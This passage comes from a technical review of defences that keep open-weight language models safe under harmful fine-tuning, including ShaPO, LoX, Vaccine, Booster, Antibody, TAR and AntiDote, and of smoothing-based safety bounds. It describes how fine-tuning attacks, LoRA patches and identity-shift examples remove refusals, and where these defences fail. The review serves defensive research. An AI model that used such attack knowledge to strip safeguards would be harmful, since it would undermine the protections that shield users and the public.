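ShaPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the safer one more likely relative to the other. The token-level version perturbs the DPO loss or one of its variants. The reward-level version uses a separate model to score how harmless each answer is, and trains the language model to agree with those scores.

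Perturbing the weights at only one step in five should add about a fifth to the number of gradient calculations. But the token-level version took 89 minutes on Llama-3-8B, compared with 46 for DPO, and 24 minutes on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 18 for DPO. A likely reason is that the published algorithm calculates the perturbation at every step and then discards it four times out of five. Calculating it only at the steps that use it could probably save much of the extra time.

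### What ShaPO was tested against

Yang and colleagues tested ShaPO on four models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. After training on one set of safety preferences, they gave each model harmful prompts from other collections. They also trained models on data with up to 40% of the preference labels swapped, so that the less safe answer was marked as better. ShaPO did better than the existing methods in both tests.

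Yang and colleagues never fine-tuned the finished models to see whether the refusals survived, so ShaPO's resistance to an attacker is still untested. New prompts and wrong labels are real problems, but neither changes the weights after release. A flat loss might help with both of these and with later fine-tuning, and they offer evidence that ShaPO flattens it. The largest curvature they measured in Llama-3-8B was 6.2 after ShaPO and 15.0 after DPO.

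The headline results also overstate what the perturbation contributes. Across the four unfamiliar collections, the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 22.9% with DPO and 1.4% with token-level ShaPO. But it was also only 2.1% with Dr. DPO, an existing method that makes training robust to unreliable labels without perturbing weights. A fairer test adds different perturbations to plain DPO and keeps everything else fixed. The two columns give attack success rates according to two automatic safety judges.

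| Weights perturbed | MD-Judge | Nemotron Safety Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Randomly chosen | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Selected by the probe | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Perturbing only the weights chosen with the probe worked better than perturbing all of them, with a gain of half a point on one judge and one point on the other. On prompts like those in the training data, it was slightly worse than no perturbation according to MD-Judge.

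This is a small gain, and the selection could even be a disadvantage against fine-tuning, because an attacker can also change the other 99% of the neurons. In the RMU experiment by Fan and colleagues, perturbing more of the model gave better protection against relearning. The probe may also detect something narrower than safety. In two of the models, the words most closely associated with its direction included many swear words and insults, and in the others much of the list was meaningless.

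Yang and colleagues did not measure general abilities, so it is unknown how much usefulness the model loses. All their measures give higher scores to safe answers, and a model that refused everything could score well on the attack tests.

### LoX: moving the weights without further training

If the aim is to release a model further inside its safety basin, a developer might be able to move it there directly. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by extending the change that alignment has already made. It uses no perturbation set or min-max training, but Zloczower and colleagues group it with the min-max methods because it is also meant to reach a flatter region.

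For each weight matrix, let ΔW be the aligned weights minus the base model's weights. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple matrices, each with a single direction of change, ordered from largest to smallest. LoX keeps the first k directions and adds more of the same change:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α U_k U_kᵀ ΔW.

The columns of U_k are the k main directions, so U_k U_kᵀ ΔW is the part of the alignment change that lies along them. With α = 1.25, that part becomes 2.25 times as large and the rest stays the same.

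Perin and colleagues choose k by adding only the main directions to the base model and finding the smallest number that restores the aligned model's safety. Three to six directions per matrix were enough. The developer needs the base model, one decomposition per matrix and a few safety tests, which take far less compute than another round of training.

They tested LoX on versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that they had aligned with DPO, using either 22,500 or 65,600 preference examples. All of these models started with an attack success rate of zero. The table shows the rate after fine-tuning, without and with LoX. The identity attack uses the "obedient agent" examples from Qi and colleagues.

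| Model and alignment examples | GSM8K maths | Alpaca | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 22,500 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69% → 81% |
| Llama-2, 65,600 | 11% → 0% | 32% → 9% | 84% → 42% |
| Mistral, 22,500 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48% → 16% |
| Mistral, 65,600 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 37% → 3% |

On the Llama-2 model with more alignment data, LoX also reduced attack success from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on Dolly, and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. These are large effects for a method that requires no training, but they depend heavily on the model. LoX hardly helped Mistral when it was fine-tuned on ordinary Alpaca data.

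The identity attack gave erratic results. The 42% in the table is the mean of three runs that ended at 12%, 38% and 77%. With a smaller α of 0.5, that model was more vulnerable with LoX (98%) than without it (84%). Using 100 directions with α = 1 lowered the rate to 7%, but a developer would have to know in advance which setting suits the attack.

LoX also failed at a higher learning rate. When Perin and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K at 0.0001, twice the rate in their main test, the model with LoX was no safer than the one without it after one epoch and less safe after two.

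### The price of extending alignment

With LoX, the main Llama-2 model's fine-tuning accuracy on GSM8K fell only slightly, from 37.1% to 36.5%. But before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered that model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5 and made its refusals very short, sometimes just "No" or "None". At α = 1.5 the output began to break down, and for the Mistral model with more alignment data, α could go no higher than 0.5. Extending all of ΔW instead of only its main directions lowered helpfulness further, to 1.53 at α = 1.25.

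Perin and colleagues explain the method by saying that fine-tuning erodes a small safety subspace, made up of the main directions of ΔW. They measure the share of the total weight change that lies in this subspace and find that it shrinks after fine-tuning. The share would shrink even if fine-tuning did not change the weights within the subspace, because any update in other directions increases the total. Their finding that models with a larger remaining share stay safer is more informative, but it is still a correlation.

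*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, by Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), challenges the idea that these directions are specific to safety. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on either maths problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main directions of the alignment change. Keeping this part made the maths update more useful and the harmful update more harmful than keeping an equally large part along random directions. When they removed the main directions from an update trained on a mixture of the two, maths ability fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate either way.

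This finding does not refute LoX's results. LoX only moves the weights further in the way alignment had already moved them, while a harmful update can use the same directions to change the weights differently. But if these directions affect the model's behaviour in general, extending the change along them will alter more than refusals, which may be why LoX made the model less helpful. The finding is also a problem for ShaPO, which is meant to protect safety while leaving other abilities free to change. However, ShaPO selects its weights with a probe, and Ponkshe and colleagues did not test that selection.

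## How do the choices of perturbation set compare?

In direct comparisons, defences that use harmful answers to find damaging weight changes usually do better than Vaccine, which perturbs embeddings and trains only on safe answers. Those defences also use more data and computation, so the comparisons do not show that their perturbation set is better. Neither approach reliably beats plain alignment under strong attacks.

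### From a weight change to an embedding shift

Changes to weights and changes to embeddings are partly interchangeable, because adding ΔW to a layer's weight matrix W shifts its output for input x by ΔW x. This shift has length at most ‖ΔW‖ · ‖x‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Suppose x has length 10 and the model has learned to refuse under any shift of length up to 1 in that layer's output. For that input, the model will then also refuse under any ΔW with a spectral norm of up to 0.1.

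Conversely, for any shift ε, the weight change ΔW = εxᵀ/‖x‖² moves the output by exactly ε and has spectral norm ‖ε‖/‖x‖. For a single layer and a single input vector with ‖x‖ = 10, an embedding radius of 1 and a weight radius of 0.1 therefore give the same set of outputs.

A real prompt has many tokens, and the same ΔW shifts all of them. If a prompt has 100 tokens with vectors of length 10, their joint length is 100, so an embedding radius of 1 for the whole prompt guarantees protection only against a ΔW with spectral norm up to 0.01. An embedding search can also push each token in its own direction, producing some combinations of shifts that no small weight change would. Some of the training may therefore prepare the model for shifts that fine-tuning would never cause.

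Changes also add up across layers. If an attacker alters 32 layers and each alteration shifts its layer's output by 1, the joint length of the shifts is √32, or about 5.7. A single radius of 1 across all layers would allow only about 0.18 for each. The later layers also receive inputs that have already moved. If the input to the second layer has moved by d, its output becomes

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(x₂ + d) = W₂x₂ + W₂d + ΔW₂x₂ + ΔW₂d.

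Vaccine trains the model on the carried-over term W₂d, because each perturbed output passes into the next layer. But a model that withstands a change to one layer while the others stay fixed may still fail when all the layers change together.

The protection is also specific to the training prompts. If another prompt produces a vector of length 30, the ΔW that shifted the first output by 1 could shift its output by 3. Even a smaller shift could break the refusal if the model never learned to refuse that prompt firmly. This gap appeared in Vaccine's results, where the loss on the training prompts stayed low but answers to new harmful prompts were often unsafe.

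Chen et al., who measured the random and worst-case basins, use the same algebra to connect fine-tuning attacks with jailbreaks. Some changes to the weights in a model's first layer have the same effect as a change to the prompt, so a model that is fragile to one may be fragile to the other. They call this a heuristic because it considers only the first layer and does not cover prompts that greatly change how the text divides into tokens.

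### Random noise or the worst direction

A developer also has to choose between preparing the model for typical changes and preparing it for the worst ones. Chen et al. argue for typical changes. Their Gaussian-augmented optimiser, GO, minimises the average loss under random noise:

average of L(θ + ε), with each entry of ε drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ.

Each step adds fresh noise to the weights, calculates the gradient at the noisy weights and uses it to update the original weights. This takes one gradient calculation instead of SAM's two.

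One experiment used GO with σ = 0.01 to pre-train a GPT-2-size model with 127 million parameters on web text. The model was then fine-tuned on Alpaca with an ordinary optimiser to measure how much of its earlier performance it lost. The comparison models used SAM or a form of dropout that adds continuous random noise during pre-training. The GO model learned more slowly at first but narrowed the gap, and it lost the least performance during fine-tuning. Models that were more robust to random noise also forgot less, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on.

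Chen et al. explain this by saying that harmless fine-tuning is meant to improve a model, so it should do less damage than random noise. That is plausible for general abilities but doubtful for refusals, since a hundred harmless Alpaca examples have been enough to break them in a much larger model. The GPT-2 experiment cannot test this because a model trained only on web text has no refusals to lose. In another of their experiments, ten steps of training on harmful AdvBench data destroyed the safety of Qwen2.5-7B but left its maths, coding and general knowledge intact. A method that prevents general forgetting could therefore still leave refusals exposed.

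The comparison with SAM may also be uneven. Over 127 million weights, noise with σ = 0.01 has a norm of about 113, whereas the SAM experiments on unlearning used a radius of 0.01. If the SAM models in this comparison used a similarly small radius, GO's training used far larger perturbations.

In safety tests, random noise did worse than worst-case perturbation in Vaccine's ablation and in most of the relearning attacks on unlearned models. Noise may work better for preserving general abilities under harmless fine-tuning, and worst-case perturbation for preserving refusals under harmful fine-tuning. To test this, a researcher would have to apply each method separately to the refusal loss of the same model, at strengths that reduce general ability equally, and then fine-tune each resulting model on harmless and on harmful data.

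### Booster: limiting the effect of a harmful step

SAM and Vaccine search for changes that make refusals less likely. Simulated-attack training instead searches for changes that make harmful answers more likely, as an attacker's own training does. Zloczower and colleagues write its general form as

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′),

where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack and R penalises whatever the developer wants to prevent at that point.

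Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step. Let f be the loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and h the loss on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. Booster minimises

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)].

The term in square brackets is the amount by which one harmful step of length α lowers the harmful loss. If the step lowers it from 2.0 to 1.5 and λ is 5, the penalty is 2.5. For a small step, this decrease is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster mainly shrinks the gradient of the harmful loss, just as SAM mainly shrinks the gradient of its own loss.

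Each update needs three gradients: that of f, that of h at the current weights w, and that of h at the weights w′ after the simulated step. The developer then updates the model along

∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)).

Like SAM, this leaves out a term with second derivatives to save time.

Booster penalises how fast the harmful loss falls, whatever its level. Over 10,000 steps of plain alignment, the harmful loss rose from 1.58 to 3.92, but with Booster it rose only to 1.74. The Booster model therefore gave harmful answers a higher probability before fine-tuning, although both models had learned their refusals almost perfectly. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on data that was 10% harmful, the plain model's harmful loss dropped quickly and was well below Booster's after 2,000 steps.

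In the main test, on film reviews with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 33.7 with plain alignment, 28.3 with Vaccine and 8.3 with Booster. Booster's relative advantage shrank when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 2,500 samples, with scores of 75.3, 73.8 and 50.9 respectively. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, Booster scored 36.7 and plain alignment 40.7.

Booster can also backfire. Raising the step length α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4, far above the score with no penalty. Using 20 harmful examples for alignment instead of 50 increased the score from 5.1 to 54.0. A developer would have to find settings that work without knowing which attack to expect.

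### Antibody: the same step as a search over a ball

Booster looks like a different kind of defence from SAM, but Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, derive almost the same method from a bounded perturbation set. They define the sharpness of the harmful loss as

L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min over ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ of L_harm(φ).

This is the largest fall in the harmful loss that any weight change of length up to ρ can achieve. They approximate the minimum with one normalised step down the harmful gradient. With a constant penalty weight, this gives Booster's update. A one-step simulated attack is an approximate search over a ball, and Booster differs from SAM applied to refusals in the loss that guides the search.

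Antibody recalculates the penalty weight at every step. With g_a as the gradient of the alignment loss and g_s as the gradient of the sharpness, its recommended setting simplifies to

λ = max(0, ξ − g_s·g_a / ‖g_s‖²),

where ξ is a constant. The weight falls when learning to refuse also flattens the harmful loss, and rises when the two goals conflict.

Antibody also trains the model to refuse after the simulated step. The developer moves the weights a distance ρ down the harmful gradient, computes the loss there on generic refusals such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and uses the gradient of that loss to update the original weights. This resembles SAM, but the perturbation follows the attacker's gradient, so it is less likely to merely make the model produce gibberish.

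Nguyen and colleagues added this post-step refusal to Booster to isolate its effect, then fine-tuned the model on GSM8K maths problems with 20% harmful data mixed in. The table gives the harmful scores.

| Fine-tuning samples | Booster | Booster + post-step refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 1,500 | 31.8 | 28.9 |
| 2,000 | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| 2,500 | 44.5 | 48.5 |

The addition helped at intermediate sizes but made results slightly worse at the largest. Training a model to refuse after one harmful fine-tuning step evidently does not keep it refusing after a long run.

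Antibody's best results depend on a component that only a fine-tuning service can use. It reweights the customer's data during training, giving less weight to examples whose answers the model assigns a low probability compared with a refusal. Someone who downloads the model would leave this step out. On GSM8K with 1,000 samples, plain alignment scored 23.9. The flatness term lowered this to 13.0, reweighting lowered it to 4.4, and post-step refusal lowered it to 1.2.

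It is unclear whether the changing penalty weight helps. In this test, the flatness term scored 13.0 (lower is better), while Booster, which differs mainly in keeping the weight constant, scored 9.1. But in a separate ablation on news classification, giving Booster the changing weight improved its score from 15.9 to 9.0.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the gradients of individual examples at the start of fine-tuning. After Antibody's alignment, harmful examples had smaller gradients than harmless ones, so the harmless examples dominated the update from each mixed batch. This effect disappears if all the data is harmful. Common optimisers such as AdamW also rescale their updates according to recent gradient sizes, so uniformly small gradients do little to slow an attacker. Shrinking the harmful gradient is therefore likely to work better against a little harmful data in a customer's dataset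 than against a deliberate attack on open weights.

### TAR and AntiDote: stronger simulated attackers

A natural response to the limits of a single step is to simulate a longer attack. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), does this after giving the model an initial safeguard:

1. Choose one type of fine-tuning attack from a prepared set, and copy the current weights θ to θ₀.
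2. Run the attack on the copy for K steps: θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α∇L_attack(θₖ).
3. At points along this path, measure how well the safeguard has survived.
4. Update the original weights to improve that result, with another loss term to preserve ordinary abilities.

To protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, TAR rewards high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over the possible tokens. To protect refusals, it rewards a preference for refusing over complying.

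Huang and colleagues tried a similar objective while developing Booster, but used ordinary prediction loss instead of entropy. Pushing up the harmful loss after the simulated step made training unstable, and the model ended up repeating a single word. This was probably because prediction loss can grow without limit, while entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They avoided the problem by penalising only the fall in the harmful loss.

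TAR's protection depends on which attacks the developer thinks to simulate. An early version failed against an attacker who fine-tuned first on ordinary data and then on biosecurity data. Adding this attack to those simulated in training lowered the accuracy it recovered from 58.7% to 29.7%. Average accuracy over all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The added attack accounted for two of the 26, so if the average weights them equally, accuracy under the other 24 fell by an average of about eight points. Training against one attack can therefore help against others, but the developers discovered this one only because the early version failed against it.

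AntiDote replaces the prepared list of attacks with a learned attacker. The attacker is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. It takes the language model's internal activations as input and generates harmful LoRA patches, and the language model learns to keep preferring safe answers with those patches in place. AntiDote calculates the model's loss on ordinary tasks without the patches.

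These patches have the same form as a real LoRA attack, but they cover only a small part of what full fine-tuning could change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 patch has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The protection also depends on how well the hypernetwork learns to produce damaging patches, because the model never trains against a patch that the hypernetwork doesn't generate.

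Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote among the methods with bounded perturbations in their tables and describe it as a simulated attack in their text. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the model must withstand a limited set of weight changes and a trained attacker chooses among them. The limit applies to the rank of these changes and to what the hypernetwork can produce, so we can infer little from it about how far from the released weights the protection extends.

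### Tests under the same attack

Nguyen and colleagues ran one of the more careful comparisons of Vaccine and Booster. They noticed that earlier studies used overlapping data for alignment, attack and evaluation, so they built separate sets. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four tasks with 20% harmful data. The table gives harmful scores averaged over three runs, except for AlpacaEval, which they ran once.

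| Fine-tuning task | Plain alignment | Vaccine | Booster | Full Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 36.3 | 44.2 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| News | 34.6 | 39.7 | 15.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K maths | 23.9 | 23.6 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| AlpacaEval instructions | 39.5 | 55.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 |

Vaccine was worse than plain alignment on three of the four tasks and about equal on the fourth. This considerably weakens the case for Vaccine, although Nguyen and colleagues did not establish whether the cleaner data caused the change. Booster's lead is large except on general instructions.

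Comparing Vaccine with Booster is not a fair test of their perturbation sets. Booster trains on harmful answers that Vaccine doesn't use, and its alignment took 5.1 hours, compared with 2.0 for Vaccine and 1.0 for plain alignment. A fairer test would give both methods the same data and computing time, and vary only the loss used to search for perturbations.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence that scales up the simulated attack, and includes TAR in its comparison. When the attack moved from harmless to harmful data, its success rate was 30.8% against PATCHER, 44.5% against ordinary supervised training with no special defence, 63.5% against Booster, 75.5% against Vaccine and 87.7% against TAR. Reversing the order of the data lowered all five rates but left the ranking unchanged. Booster again did better than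 Vaccine, but all three older defences did worse than ordinary supervised training. PATCHER's result suggests that stronger simulated attacks can help, though TAR's shows that simulating several steps is not enough.

Zloczower and colleagues also used one attack throughout their six-defence experiment, but they did not design the experiment to rank perturbation sets. They used a validation test of safety and capability to choose the settings for Vaccine, VAA and SAM-based unlearning, but for Booster they used the last checkpoint of its training run. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the choice of defence made almost no difference by the end of the attack.

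The VAA experiments come closest to a fair comparison of embedding and weight perturbation. With the same safety data, VAA without its grouping of examples scored 1.3 points lower than Vaccine on film reviews with 10% harmful data. That gap is too small to favour either kind of perturbation, and VAA also differs from Vaccine in strengthening its perturbation gradually.

The experiments described here include no matched comparison of random and worst-case weight changes on refusals, or of AntiDote's generated patches and TAR's simulated runs. They also do not test whether perturbing only selected weights protects against later fine-tuning better than perturbing all of them.

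### Combining Vaccine and Booster

If embedding and weight perturbations protect against different things, combining them should help. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the refusal loss in Booster's objective with Vaccine's worst-case version of that loss. They used only 500 alignment examples and scored the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Fine-tuning samples | Vaccine | Booster | Both |
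|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.7 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 60.2 | 26.6 | 23.8 |
| 1,500 | 72.2 | 47.5 | 44.4 |
| 2,000 | 74.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 |
| 2,500 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 68.7 |

The combination had the lowest harmful score at every dataset size, three to six points below Booster's. This consistency suggests a small but real benefit, though the combination requires a fourth gradient calculation per step and lowers average task accuracy by 0.7 points. The model still became unsafe on larger datasets.

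Akram and colleagues published a similar combination, VaccineBooster, in November 2026. They aligned Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on 500 examples, all harmful. The moderation score comes from an OpenAI tool that rates content from 0 to 1, with lower scores for safer answers.

| Method | Moderation score | Refusals after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 20% |
| VaccineBooster, repeated | 0.329 | 40% |
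| Vaccine alone | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster alone | 0.401 | 50% |

Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing embeddings makes the content of answers safer, while Booster's penalty preserves explicit refusals. Their evidence is much too weak to support this. They used ten prompts, so each refusal changes the rate by ten percentage points, and the main comparison uses only one run per method. When they repeated the VaccineBooster run, its refusal rate doubled. They calculate that even the gap between 50% and 20% is not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

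They also gave Booster's penalty a weight of 0.001, while Huang and colleagues used 5. The penalty therefore probably had little effect, and "Booster alone" may have been close to plain alignment. Their results cannot rule this out because they did not test plain alignment. When they raised the weight from 0.001 to 0.1 in VaccineBooster, the moderation score fell from 0.329 to 0.283 and refusals fell from 40% to 30%, the opposite of what the proposed division of roles would predict.

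### The methods side by side

In the table, a pass is one gradient calculation, and plain alignment takes one pass per step. The methods' radii are not comparable because they measure changes in different spaces and over different numbers of layers and weights.

| Method | Space | Bound | Inner solver | Data needed | Cost | Best-supported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Attention-layer outputs | One L2 radius across layers | One step up the refusal loss | Harmful prompts with safe answers | 2 passes | Modest protection in some tests, none in others |
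| T-Vaccine | Outputs of sampled layers | One L2 radius across those layers | As Vaccine | Also some harmful answers | 2 passes, about a third less memory | Lower memory use |
| SAM-based unlearning | Weights | L2 radius | One step up the forget loss | Material to forget and to retain | 3 passes instead of 2 | Slower relearning from a few repeated examples |
| VAA | Weights | L2 radius | One step up a group's refusal loss | Safety data, plus harmful data for a trial run | About 1.5 passes, plus the trial run | Lower harmful scores than Vaccine in the same tests |
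| ShaPO | Weights of about 1% of neurons | L2 radius | One step up the preference loss | Pairs of safer and less safe answers | 1.3 to 1.9 times the training time | Slightly safer answers to new prompts |
| LoX | Weights | None; a fixed extension of the alignment change | None | Base and aligned models, safety tests | No training | Large gains on one Llama-2 model |
| GO | Weights | Typical size set by σ | Random draw | Ordinary training text | 1 pass | Less general forgetting in a small model |
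| Booster | Weights | Step length α | One step down the harmful loss | Safe and harmful answers | 3 passes | Lower harmful scores than Vaccine on mixed data |
| Antibody, alignment stage | Weights | L2 radius | One step down the harmful loss | Safe and harmful answers, generic refusals | 5.8 times the training time | Lower harmful scores than plain alignment on mixed data |
| TAR | Weights | K steps of the chosen attacks | Simulated fine-tuning | Attack data and ordinary data | K attack steps per simulation, plus the outer update | Resistance to the kinds of attack it simulates |
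| AntiDote | Weights, through LoRA patches | Rank and the hypernetwork's output | Trained hypernetwork | Safety preferences and ordinary data | Training a second network | No matched comparison |
| Vaccine + Booster | Embeddings and weights | A separate bound for each | One step for each | As Booster | 4 passes | Harmful scores a few points below Booster's |

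## What does the mathematics guarantee?

The mathematics guarantees very little about a model's safety after fine-tuning. Min-max training by itself shows only that the model withstood the changes tried during training. A theorem about random noise gives a bound that holds for any dataset and any optimiser, but in its worked example the bound stops guaranteeing anything long before a real fine-tuning run would end. Some other proofs assume that the person doing the fine-tuning cooperates, and others don't hold against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

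### Three claims a developer might make

After min-max training, a developer might make any of three claims:

- **Low loss at the tested changes.** The alignment loss is low at the perturbations that the search found during training.
- **Low loss throughout the ball.** The alignment loss is low for every change of length up to ρ.
- **Safety after any training run.** The model keeps refusing, whatever data, optimiser and number of steps someone uses.

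Training with a one-step search supports only the claim about tested changes. The search returns a single change δ* within the ball, so L(θ + δ*) is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. A longer search may find a more damaging change, but it cannot show that no worse one exists. Strictly, even the claim about tested changes applies only to the last few batches, because training kept updating the weights after the earlier ones.

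In image recognition, a similar defence called adversarial training countered one-step attacks, so attackers developed multi-step attacks, according to *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025).

To prove low loss throughout the ball, a developer would also need to know how sharply the loss can curve anywhere inside it. If the curvature never exceeds β, then every change δ of length up to ρ satisfies

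L(θ + δ) ≤ L(θ) + ρ‖g‖ + ½βρ².

Suppose the loss is 0.02, the gradient has length 0.1 and ρ is 0.1. With β = 1, the loss cannot exceed 0.035 anywhere in the ball. With β = 1,000, the limit is 5.03, high enough to allow complete failure. Min-max training may lower the curvature, but it does not provide a value for β.

Even a proof for the whole ball would not guarantee that the model stays safe after every training run. A run can leave the ball, and according to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, training that at first avoids the safety-critical directions can later bend towards them. The alignment loss is also an average over the developer's own safety prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a limit on average degradation can hold while the model gets much worse on a minority of prompts. For example, if the average loss rises by only 0.05, the loss on one prompt in a hundred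 could have risen by 5.

### Bounding a noised model

The strongest available bound comes from Chen et al., and it applies to a noised version of the model. Before the model answers, someone draws a random change ε, with every entry from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and adds it to the weights. Let S(θ) be a safety score between 0 and 1, such as the share of AdvBench prompts that the model answers safely. The smoothed score is its average over the noise:

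p(θ) = average of S(θ + ε).

A model has a σ-basin if the noise costs it little, meaning that S(θ) − p(θ) ≤ τ for some small tolerance τ.

Two theorems then limit how far the smoothed score can fall when fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ′, a distance D = ‖θ′ − θ‖. The weak theorem is

p(θ′) ≥ p(θ) − D / (σ√(2π)),

and the strong theorem is

p(θ′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ)) − D/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The strong theorem never gives a worse bound than the weak one. Both theorems come from randomised smoothing, a technique that other researchers developed to protect classifiers from altered inputs. The new step is adding the noise to a language model's weights to bound the damage from fine-tuning.

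### Why averaging limits the change

A tiny change to the weights can make a single network's score jump, but it changes the smoothed score only slightly, because the smoothed score is an average over a cloud of networks with nearby weights. If the centre of the cloud moves a little, the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so their averages are close.

The weak theorem follows from a short calculation. The rate at which p changes as the weights move in a direction u of length 1 is

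average of S(θ + ε)(ε·u) / σ².

This formula contains the network's score S, which lies between 0 and 1, but no derivative of the network. The average is largest when S is 1 wherever ε·u is positive and 0 elsewhere. For Gaussian noise, this maximum is 1/(σ√(2π)), so p can never change faster than that.

For the strong theorem, the most damaging arrangement of the unsafe networks is a flat wall perpendicular to the direction of fine-tuning, with every network beyond it unsafe. If 90% of the cloud is on the safe side, the wall is 1.28σ from the centre, because 90% of a Gaussian distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. If fine-tuning then moves the centre σ towards the wall, the centre ends up 0.28σ from the wall and 61% of the cloud is still on the safe side. Nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the model, because the unsafe networks could be arranged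 this way.

### The bound for Qwen2.5-7B

Using 100,000 random samples with σ = 0.003, Chen et al. estimated that the smoothed safety of Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench is at least 0.9. The table shows what the theorems guarantee from a starting value of 0.9, and what the strong theorem would guarantee from 0.99.

| Distance the weights move | Weak theorem, from 0.9 | Strong theorem, from 0.9 | Strong theorem, from 0.99 |
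|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

These distances measure the change in the whole weight vector, not in each weight. For a model that starts at 0.9, the strong bound falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.0038. The paper puts the edge of its "guaranteed region" at 0.01, but at that distance the same model might answer only 2% of the prompts safely.

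A higher starting score extends the guarantee to much greater distances. A perfect smoothed score would guarantee safety at any distance, since Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, but no finite test can establish a perfect score. If all 100,000 samples had been safe, the same statistical method would have given a lower limit of about 0.99995 on the score, and the bound would have fallen to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.012.

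### Why the noise can be so much longer than the guarantee

Noise with σ = 0.003 on each of 7.6 billion weights has a total length of about 260 (σ√d, where d is the number of weights). The basin size of 251 that Chen et al. report comes from the same calculation, with the number of weights rounded to seven billion. The model stays safe under most random changes of length 260, but the theorem guarantees a score of at least 0.5 only for changes of length up to 0.0038, which is almost 70,000 times shorter.

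The gap arises because noise of this size moves the weights only about 0.003 in any one direction. A flat boundary with unsafe networks beyond it could be 0.0038 away, and nine out of ten random draws would still land on the safe side. Testing with noise cannot rule out such a boundary, however long the noise vector is. For a fixed σ, adding weights to the model lengthens this vector but does not extend the guarantee.

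Measured fine-tuning runs fall between these two lengths. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved Qwen2.5-7B by 0.25 at a learning rate of 0.000003 and by 3.14 at 0.00001. The harmful run on AdvBench moved it much less, by 0.071, but that is still about 18 times 0.0038. At a distance of 0.071, the strong theorem gives a positive number smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

If this was the ten-step attack that the paper describes elsewhere, the average step was at least 0.0071 long. A single step of that length exceeds the distance at which the guarantee falls to one half.

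An appendix to the paper gives σ as 0.03 for the same example, ten times the value in the main text and the table of distances. Even then, the guarantee after the harmful run would be only 0.14. If the smoothed score started at 0.9, σ would have to be about 0.055 to guarantee a score of 0.5 after that run. A developer cannot simply add that much noise, because it also damages the model's other abilities. Along one random direction, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003 and to zero at 0.006.

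The guaranteed distance is small even compared with the precision of stored weights. In bfloat16, a common storage format, a weight of about 0.02 can change only in steps of roughly 0.00012. A distance of 0.0038 is enough to move about a thousand such weights, out of the model's 7.6 billion, by one step each.

### Who adds the noise?

The theorems bound the smoothed score, not the score of the fine-tuned weights. Harmful networks could occupy a region so thin that random noise almost never lands in it. Fine-tuning could move the weights into that region while nearly all noised copies of them still refuse. The theorems would still hold, but the attacker would have a harmful model and no reason to add noise before running it.

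The same condition caused no difficulty when Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) used the method earlier, in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, to recognise stolen copies of image classifiers. The owner trains the network to give particular answers to a secret set of trigger images, which act as a watermark. To check a suspect model, the owner adds noise to several copies of its weights and takes the median accuracy on those images. The certificate guarantees that this median stays high unless the thief has moved the weights by more than a certain distance. The thief cannot leave out the noise because the owner runs the check, whereas with refusals the person running the model decides whether to add it.

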